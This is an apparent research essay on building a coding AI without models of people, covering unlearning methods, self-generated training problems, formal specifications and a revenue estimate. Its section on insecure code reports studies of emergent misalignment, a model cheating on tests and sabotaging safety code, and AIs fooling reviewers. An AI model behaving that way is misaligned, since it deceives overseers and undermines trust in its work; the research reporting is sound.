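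Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, went further by working with models that other companies had already trained. Each layer of these models contains many small networks called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. They counted how often the router chose each expert for dangerous text and for general text, then copied the experts with the largest difference. Further training moved the dangerous knowledge into the copies, which they then deleted. They also removed some of the dangerous knowledge that remained elsewhere in the models.

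After further ordinary training, one model's accuracy on questions about dangerous biology rose from 32 to 43 percent, where guessing would give 25. With the best competing method, it rose from 44 to 78 percent. But the step that selects experts would be difficult to apply to knowledge about people, because general text is mostly by and about people, so the router would choose much the same experts for general text as for text about people.

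The table compares the five attempts. Their tests differ, so it can't rank the methods.

| Work | What it removed | Largest model (parameters) | Evidence of removal | Cost to other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Weapons-related biology | 6.9 billion | Near chance when the questions came without a list of answers | None observed |
| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | 1.8 billion | Near chance on two medical exams | None noticeable on other exam subjects |
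| Shilov and colleagues | Spanish; biology | 254 million | Relearning biology took seven times as long as after a standard removal method | About 5 to 6 percent more computing power |
| Roland and colleagues | Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, Lisp | 5 billion | Close to the results of filtering | Small |
| Jin and colleagues | Dangerous biology and cybersecurity | 35 billion | Up to 48 points lower on biology questions | Less than 3 points on a general exam |

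None of these projects tried to remove knowledge of people. The closest hint comes from a small experiment by Roland and colleagues with children's stories on 48 topics. When they filtered out every story labeled "A Deadline or Time Limit", the model still predicted such stories as well as an unfiltered model did 65 percent of the way through training. It presumably learned most of what it needed from the other stories, which used the same simple language and similar characters. Medicine was much easier to isolate in Rathi and Radford's work, though their models were also far larger.

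Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested whether such overlap makes removal more harmful. They trained six small models that kept biology separate from other subjects to different degrees, then tried three methods of removing the biology. Removing the same amount of biology did about four times as much damage to other knowledge in the most entangled model as in the least entangled ones with two of the methods, and about 1.3 times as much with the third. If knowledge of people is more entangled with language than biology is, removing it would probably cause larger losses than the small ones in the table.

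Removing a specific behavior may be easier than removing knowledge about people. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the method to behavior during reinforcement learning. When the system detects an unwanted behavior, it blocks the training update to the parameters that developers will keep and doubles the update to a part they can remove. A developer might use this to remove an AI's habit of writing comments to win over reviewers, if the system could detect those comments, but the AI might still know how to persuade a reviewer.

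### Learning from machine-generated problems

Kumar and Garrabrant suggested that an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual world would be much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human writing and video. Programming suits this approach unusually well because a computer can generate a problem, run the AI's program and check the result without using anything a person wrote about people.

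DeepMind's AlphaDev, which Daniel Mankowitz and colleagues described in 2023, is probably the closest thing to a restricted coding AI that has produced useful software. It learned without any human text. It started with an empty program and added one low-level machine instruction at a time, and reinforcement learning rewarded it for sorting test inputs correctly and quickly. Some of its routines became part of a widely used C++ library. But it wrote very short programs for a task that people had already defined exactly, such as sorting three numbers. It could not have read or changed the invoicing program.

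An AI needs more varied problems to learn a wider range of programming. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues had one language model both invent and solve problems. The model might write a short program and choose an input, and a computer would run the program to find the output. The model then had to predict the output from the program and input, find an input that would produce the output, or reconstruct the program from examples. It got no reward for inventing problems that it always or never solved. For the rest, it got a larger reward for harder problems.

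This training raised the average coding score of a model with 7 billion parameters by about five points without using any problems supplied by people. But Zhao and colleagues started with a pretrained language model, so they didn't remove anything it had already learned about people. When they repeated the experiment with a version of Meta's Llama, the model wrote, while inventing a problem, that it aimed to outsmart "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans", an idea it can't have got from the Python problems.

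Nobody has shown that a model trained on random programs can learn to write commercial software without human examples. Most business software depends on thousands of arbitrary choices people made, such as the names of library functions and the format of a bank's payment file. An AI could discover some of these by experimenting with the libraries, whereas a programmer can look them up in the manual.

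### Instructions in ordinary language

Even if a developer solved these problems, clients would still want to write tickets in English. An AI that learns English from human writing also learns what people mention together, what they leave out and what they tend to want. Manuals and technical standards would teach it a narrower kind of English, but their writers still assume readers can fill gaps.

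A formal input language avoids much of this. The main rule for the wholesaler's export could read:

{*i* ∈ invoices : balance(*i*) > 0 and today − due(*i*) > 30 and not disputed(*i*)}

The names "balance" and "disputed" still tell a reader something about the business, but a program could replace them:

{*x* ∈ *A* : *f*(*x*) > 0 and *t* − *g*(*x*) > 30 and not *h*(*x*)}

The AI could write a correct filter from the second version without knowing that the filter concerned money. The number 30 still reflects how long somebody was willing to wait, but the formula doesn't show that. General models can already write verified code from formal specifications, although they learned to program partly from English.

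Somebody still has to turn the ticket into the formula, as with any other specification. The existing code is harder to handle. A program can replace its names before the AI sees them and restore them afterwards, but it can't invent good names for new functions. Software also has to communicate with people. When an export fails, a branch head needs a message explaining what to do next, and an AI that had never learned how people read would need someone else to write it.

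A formal language lets a developer avoid training on ordinary text but makes more work for the client. Meeting the weaker bars may not require strict formality. An AI that had read technical manuals but no psychology or fiction might understand "unpaid for more than 30 days".

### Insecure code and bad character

Some research suggests that today's models connect code with character, as well as with the habits of the people who write it. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with security holes without mentioning them. The researchers had removed comments and suspicious names from the code. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight questions they had selected, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, including that AI should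 enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o never did. On a wider set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 percent. The researchers called the effect "emergent misalignment".

In a comparison experiment, the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and training on the same kind of code did not make the model hostile. The vulnerabilities alone therefore can't explain the result. It apparently depended on what the exchange implied about the assistant, since secretly giving a customer dangerous code is malicious in a way that helping a teacher is not.

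Researchers at OpenAI later found patterns of activity inside models with this problem that they called "misaligned personas". The pattern that controlled the effect most strongly was also active when a model processed quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it improved a misaligned one. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a related effect in reinforcement learning on programming tasks. A model that learned to cheat on its tests also began to sabotage code for safety research. When Anthropic told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated but misbehaved less widely.

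These results support the skeptics on one point: a general model's knowledge of code is connected to its knowledge of people. They also suggest a possible safety reason to separate the two. A model that had never learned what a malicious person is like might learn to write insecure code without becoming hostile in other ways. But it might also be less able to recognize insecure code as harmful, and so produce it more readily. All these experiments used models trained on ordinary human writing, so they can't show what a model trained on filtered data would do.

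### The experiment nobody has done

No published work describes a restricted coding AI that has been trained and tested against competitive general ones. A useful experiment would train at least three models with the same design, computing power and collection of code:

- A general model would also read ordinary text.
- A restricted model would read only text that had passed a filter for information about people, and its code would have comments and revealing names removed.
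- A control model would read ordinary text, but with as much removed at random as the filter had taken out of the restricted model's collection.

The restricted model would be trained on less text overall as well as less text about people, so the control is needed to separate the two effects. All three models would then receive the same reinforcement learning from automatic tests, with no human ratings.

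The researchers would first have to check that the filter had worked. They could test whether each model can identify what a character in a short story mistakenly believes, or which of two correct programs a reviewer would prefer. They should repeat these tests after a little fine-tuning on ordinary text, since hidden knowledge would come back much faster than a model could learn it from scratch. They would also need to put the questions in a form every model could read, so that they didn't mistake poor English for ignorance of people.

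Each model would then attempt the same jobs from formal specifications, complete English descriptions and vague tickets, with and without a chance to ask questions. The gap between the control and restricted models on complete specifications would show how much technical skill the filter had removed. If that gap was small but the restricted model did much worse than the control on vague tickets, the researchers would have measured the value of being able to infer what people mean, which earlier experiments could not do.

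The researchers could also test the audit argument. Reviewers would accept or reject programs without seeing a set of hidden tests, and the researchers would then use those tests to count how many accepted programs were correct. A model that programs better would score well even if it was also good at fooling reviewers, so the comparison should use jobs that the models get right equally often. If reviewers then made fewer mistakes with the restricted model, that would be the first direct evidence that the restriction makes code easier to check.

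The experiment would have to include models of several sizes, because a result from small models might not hold for one that a company could sell. Luo and colleagues found that ordinary text helped at small budgets but hurt at larger ones, and Rathi and Radford's filter was more effective in larger models.

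## How much coding revenue an AI without models of people could earn

Training a restricted model large enough to sell would be expensive, so a developer would first want to know what it might earn. Because nobody sells one yet, the developer would have to start from what customers pay for general coding AIs and estimate how much of that spending a restricted one could win.

### Anthropic's accounts and coding's share of them

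Anthropic is the best company to start with, because it depends heavily on coding and recently had to publish its accounts. On October 26, it submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American regulators require before a company sells shares to the public. Anthropic's revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. An amendment a week later added the third quarter, when revenue was $16.96 billion, more than in the previous six months, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*.

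Run-rate revenue, which scales recent revenue up to a full year, is higher still because the company is growing fast. The Hungarian newspaper Magyar Nemzet, in *Minden korábbi rekordot megdöntött az Anthropic tőzsdei bevezetése* (2026), reported a run rate of $81 billion at the end of October and named Claude Code as the main source of growth. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile for investors, estimates $80 billion. Revenue for all of 2026 will be much lower. Goldman Sachs, the lead bank on the share sale, expects $53 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s giant IPO puts the heat on OpenAI*.

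Sacra also relays that 79 percent of the revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who pay for what they use, and 21 percent from subscriptions. Engineers can use Claude Code either way, so we can't tell from this split how much of the revenue is for coding.

Anthropic last gave a figure for Claude Code alone in February 2026, when the product's revenue run rate was above $2.5 billion, or about 18 percent of the company's total of $14 billion. Coding's share of Anthropic's revenue is at least that large, because other companies' coding tools also run on Claude. PitchBook (2026), an investment-data company, repeats the $2.5 billion figure and credits Claude Code with 54 percent of enterprise coding.

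The available figures for the wider market come from accounts, company announcements and press reports dating from different months. Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent, GitHub Copilot is Microsoft's coding assistant, and Lovable builds applications for people who can't program.

| Business | Recent figure | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, all products | $16.96 billion, July to September 2026 | Filed |
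| Anthropic, all products | $81 billion run rate, October 2026 | Reported |
| Claude Code | Over $2.5 billion run rate, February 2026 | Company-stated |
| OpenAI, all products | $35 billion expected for 2026 | Reported |
| Cursor | About $2 billion run rate, early 2026 | Reported |
| GitHub Copilot | 4.7 million paying subscribers, January 2026 | Company-stated |
| Lovable | $200 million run rate, November 2025 | Company-stated |

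Use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has grown rapidly in recent months, but the Hindustan Times gives no revenue for it.

Adding up the rows would count some money twice. The Decoder's *Anthropic could soon be valued at $170 billion* (2025) reports that Cursor had a run rate of $500 million while buying models from Anthropic. Customers' payments to Cursor were Cursor's revenue, and any part it passed on to Anthropic was also Anthropic's revenue. The companies also count revenue differently. Anthropic includes everything customers spend on Claude through cloud providers, whereas OpenAI first subtracts the provider's share.

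Estimating from Anthropic alone is safer, though it requires guessing how much of its revenue comes from coding. In January 2026, Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on what people use Claude for, found that computing and mathematical tasks made up nearly half of the requests that businesses' software sends to Claude. The heaviest users are nearly always software engineers, according to the Hindustan Times, so coding's share of revenue is probably larger than its share of requests. If coding brings in between half and three-quarters of revenue, Anthropic's coding run rate is **about $40 billion to $61 billion**.

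Some of that revenue may not come from software work. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports Anthropic's estimate that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms. These probably include rival laboratories that buy Claude's answers to train their own models. Anthropic also earns money from failed attempts, because customers pay by use. If an agent misunderstands a ticket and has to redo the work, the customer usually pays for both versions.

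### Four kinds of coding work

Nobody has published a breakdown of coding revenue by type of work. The Economic Index comes closest, but it counts conversations, which can range from a quick question to part of a port like Bun's. Languages for websites and apps were the most common in its study of 500,000 coding conversations from early 2025, with JavaScript and TypeScript accounting for 31 percent and HTML and CSS for another 28 percent. Building parts of user interfaces accounted for 12 percent of the conversations. In the January 2026 edition, the most common task in Claude's own apps was correcting software errors, at 6 percent of all conversations.

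The shares in the next table are assumptions, chosen to make a calculation possible.

| Kind of work | Assumed share of coding revenue | Need for human models | Confidence about the need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migration, optimization and repair | 35% | Low | Fairly high |
| Features in existing products | 40% | Depends on the specification | Low |
| New applications for non-programmers | 10% | High | Fairly high |
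| Code written to get office work done | 15% | High | Moderate |

In Lientz and Swanson's old survey of maintenance, managers reported spending about as much effort on repairs and adaptations together as on enhancements for users, which partly supports the two largest shares. Features get a slightly larger share here because developers also build new products. The remaining quarter is a guess.

Code migration, optimization and repair need models of people least, because the old program, a measured speed or an error message usually determines the right result. But the evidence so far comes only from general-purpose AI models.

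Features are the hardest to judge because a product manager may specify everything in a paragraph or write only a single line, like the ticket about overdue invoices. The customers who pay most are at least the most likely to employ a product manager. Sacra reports that about 11,900 customers, each spending $100,000 or more a year, supplied 74 percent of Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months.

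A hair salon owner who asks Lovable for a booking system has no analyst and can't read the code, so the AI has to think of cancellations, double bookings and customers who don't turn up. Without some idea of what salon owners worry about, it couldn't choose good examples to show them.

In office work, code is often used once and discarded. A finance director who asks an AI for a chart of late payers for the board may never learn that the AI wrote a program to draw it. The program is simple, but the director judges the chart by whether the board will understand it, and writing an exact specification could take longer than drawing the chart by hand. Anthropic and OpenAI now sell agents for this kind of work, so its share of revenue may grow.

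### The buyer's full cost

A buyer pays for more than the AI. People have to describe the job, and someone has to review the result and arrange corrections. If *p* is the price of the AI, *s* the cost of specifying and *r* the expected cost of rework, the total is *p* + *s* + *r*. A restricted coding AI (R) is the better purchase than a general one (G) only if:

*p*(G) − *p*(R) > [*s*(R) − *s*(G)] + [*r*(R) − *r*(G)]

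The left side is the discount, and the right side is the cost of the extra human work. The discount can't exceed *p*(G), because the restricted AI's price can't be negative. So if the extra human work costs more than the general AI, the general AI is the better buy even when the restricted one is free.

Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million tokens it reads and $20 per million it writes, according to Sacra. If the wholesaler's export takes 3 million tokens of reading and 200,000 of writing (both invented figures), this general AI costs $12 + $4 = $16. Suppose the restricted AI costs half as much.

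An analyst's time costs $60 an hour. The analyst spends half an hour answering the general AI's questions, or two hours writing the full specification that the restricted AI needs. A round of rework costs $100. The general AI's work needs a round 30 percent of the time, and the restricted AI's 20 percent, because its instructions are more complete.

| Illustrative cost of the export | General AI | Restricted AI |
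|---|---|---|
| Price of the AI | $16 | $8 |
| Specifying | $30 | $120 |
| Expected rework | $30 | $20 |
| **Total** | **$76** | **$148** |

The restricted AI costs the wholesaler nearly twice as much, even though it has a lower price and makes fewer mistakes. Even if it were free, the total cost would be $140. It costs less only if the analyst can finish the specification in under 48 minutes.

The result changes if the wholesaler would have written the full specification anyway, perhaps because an auditor requires one. The general AI would then cost $16 + $120 + $20 = $156, and the restricted AI would be $8 cheaper.

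The result also changes when a job uses a lot of computing and leaves few questions open. On the Bun port, a restricted AI at half the price would have saved about $82,500, enough to pay the same analyst for 1,375 hours. The savings grow with the amount of computing, while the extra human work grows with the number of decisions that nobody has written down. Large migrations therefore suit a restricted AI well, because they use a lot of computing and leave few such decisions, while small features suit it poorly.

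Some buyers now spend enough on AI for a discount to matter. Rai reported in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that the company's own use of Claude, valued at the prices it charges customers, has exceeded its monthly personnel costs since April 2026. Those costs exclude pay in shares, and an AI company that doesn't have to pay list price will use more than most. But Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* notes that some organizations have already cut back on AI because of its cost.

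A restricted AI might also save money on review, if Kumar and Garrabrant are right that its work is easier to judge. In the invoice example, that saving would have to be very large to close the gap, because even eliminating the $20 of expected rework would leave the restricted AI $52 behind.

Buying a second AI means extra work, such as security checks, contracts and training. A wholesaler that already has a general AI for emails and spreadsheets can avoid this by giving it the ticket. Customers also seem to like getting several kinds of work from one supplier. More than half of Anthropic's customers who spend at least $100,000 a year now use both its developer platform and at least one of its finished applications, up from around 30 percent at the end of 2025, according to Financial Express' report on the amended filing.

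### Price cuts and the value of a specification

The calculation so far assumes that general AIs keep their present prices, but those prices have been falling quickly. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20 percent in September 2026, after a fivefold cut by OpenAI in July. According to figures from the research company Morningstar cited in the same article, the price of processing text fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents, a drop of 97 percent.

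As general AIs get cheaper, a restricted AI can offer less of a discount. If the general AI in the invoice example fell to a fifth of its current price, it would cost $3.20. A free restricted AI would then save the wholesaler about what three minutes of the analyst's time costs.

Specified work is particularly exposed to price competition. When a job comes with a good test suite, the buyer can run the same tests on programs from several suppliers and pay for the cheapest one that passes. Because the buyer doesn't need to trust the supplier's judgment, the job suits a restricted AI, but it suits a cheap general model equally well. Open models, which anyone can download and run, are the obvious rivals. The Chinese company Moonshot charges half as much for its Kimi K3.1 Pro as Anthropic does for Opus 5.5.

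Still, buyers have not treated all models as interchangeable. On Vercel, a platform for developers, open models handled 13 percent of the text in April 2026 and more than half in August, yet Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the spending. If Anthropic handled less than half of the text, its customers paid at least about 1.9 times as much per unit of text as other providers' customers. Price cuts have also done only modest damage to Anthropic's revenue. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that lower prices and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, third-quarter revenue would have been about 3.5 percent higher.

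The Vercel figures don't distinguish specified from unspecified work, so the cheaper models may have been used for easy jobs, whether or not those jobs were well specified. Investors who spoke to the Hindustan Times expect businesses to give simple work to cheaper models and pay more for tasks that take hours or days. In that case, difficulty would keep prices up more than vague specifications would. A restricted AI that was among the best at hard engineering could earn good money porting a large program, although it might earn little or nothing for a simple export.

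An AI without models of people would have to stay among the best. In the latest quarter that Yeni Şafak describes, more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue came from models less than six months old. Customers often switch to a new model just because their supplier recommends it, so this figure exaggerates how much they care about small improvements. But a developer that needed an extra six months to filter its data and check the result would be selling a model as old as those that bring in less than a fifth of Anthropic's revenue.

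The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter on a period when its models were weaker relative to OpenAI's. If that is right, even a small loss of technical skill from removing an AI's models of people could be costly. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products is approaching saturation. A new seller would then have to take customers from existing sellers.

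Total spending can hold steady or grow even when prices fall. Malik Ahmed Khan, a Morningstar analyst, argues that even a 90 percent price cut wouldn't shrink spending on AI if use kept growing at its present pace. After such a cut, customers would have to use ten times as much AI to spend the same amount. Optimization could use that much, because a search for faster code can always try more candidates. Feature development would need someone to write ten times as many specifications.

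### Revenue with general rivals on sale

We estimate how much of every $100 of today's coding revenue a restricted AI could earn. We multiply each kind of work's assumed share of the $100 by the fraction of that work the restricted AI wins, then add the results. We then multiply the total by *k*, the restricted AI's price as a fraction of what general AIs earn for the same work today.

The recent price cuts suggest that *k* is 0.2 if competition for specified work leads to cuts like OpenAI's, and 0.8 if it leads only to cuts like Anthropic's in September. Kimi's price suggests a middle value of 0.5.

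The share of each kind of work that a restricted AI would win is a judgment. A usable description of a job is not enough for it to win that job, because general AIs are also on sale and can use the same description. Suppose it wins 10 to 60 percent of migration, optimization and repair work, 0 to 20 percent of feature work, and none of the work from non-programmers and office workers, who would have little reason to choose it.

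- **Low:** 0.2 × (35 × 0.10 + 40 × 0) = $0.70
- **Middle:** 0.5 × (35 × 0.35 + 40 × 0.10) = $8.13
- **High:** 0.8 × (35 × 0.60 + 40 × 0.20) = $23.20

A restricted AI would therefore keep **between about 1 and 23 percent** of the revenue. Changing one assumption at a time, while holding the others at their middle values, shows which of them matter most:

| Assumption | Range | Revenue kept from each $100 |
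|---|---|---|
| Price relative to today's | 20% to 80% | $3.25 to $13.00 |
| Share won of migration, optimization and repair | 10% to 60% | $3.75 to $12.50 |
| Size of that kind of work | 20% to 50% of revenue | $5.96 to $10.29 |
| Share won of features | 0% to 20% | $6.13 to $10.13 |

Price has the largest effect on revenue, and the share of migrations and repairs won has nearly as large an effect. The share of features won has less than half the effect of price because the restricted AI wins so few of them, even though features are the largest kind of work.

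Applying the percentages to Anthropic's estimated coding run rate gives roughly $0.3 billion to $14 billion a year, with a middle value of about $4 billion. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Sacra. A company that sold only the restricted AI would spend less on serving customers because it would have fewer of them, but it would spend just as much to train a model as good as its rivals'. At the middle estimate, it would probably struggle to pay for its next model.

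A company that already sells a general AI could more easily afford to offer a restricted version too, especially if removable modules like those of Roland and colleagues let it train both at once. This would give the safety proposal a source of revenue, but the company would still be building the general AI, which is the more dangerous of the two.

### Revenue without general rivals

If a law or an agreement took strong general coding AIs off the market, the wholesaler would compare the restricted AI with a human programmer instead. Half a day of a programmer's time at $60 an hour costs $240, before any questions or rework, so the restricted AI would be the better purchase at $148.

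Suppose the restricted AI wins 60 to 90 percent of migration, optimization and repair work, 20 to 60 percent of feature work, and up to 20 percent of the other two kinds of work, at today's prices.

- **Low:** 35 × 0.60 + 40 × 0.20 = $29.00
- **High:** 35 × 0.90 + 40 × 0.60 + 10 × 0.20 + 15 × 0.20 = $60.50

An AI without models of people would keep **about 29 to 61 percent** of the coding revenue, or roughly $12 billion to $37 billion a year at Anthropic's present scale. This is close to the earlier estimate that a third to three-fifths of tasks arrive with a usable description, but the agreement isn't independent confirmation because the same evidence guided the choice of percentages.

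With every assumption at its middle value, removing the general rivals raises revenue from $8 to $45 for each $100. This increase is nearly four times the effect of moving the price across its whole range. Part of it comes from the price recovering from half of today's level. The price could rise further because a human programmer costs much more than the AI, but competition among several companies selling restricted AIs would probably bring it back down.

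Anthropic seems unlikely to give up its general models if its competitors keep theirs. According to Yeni Şafak, the company warned in its prospectus that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors without similar constraints. Thezvi takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic won't slow model development unless the rest of the industry does too.

Even an agreement among all the companies would not remove every rival, because customers could keep running open models they have already downloaded. Sacra notes that Cursor built Composer 2.5 on one of Moonshot's open models. These models would gradually fall behind a restricted AI that kept improving, but for a small ticket like the wholesaler's export, an older general model might remain cheaper for a long time.
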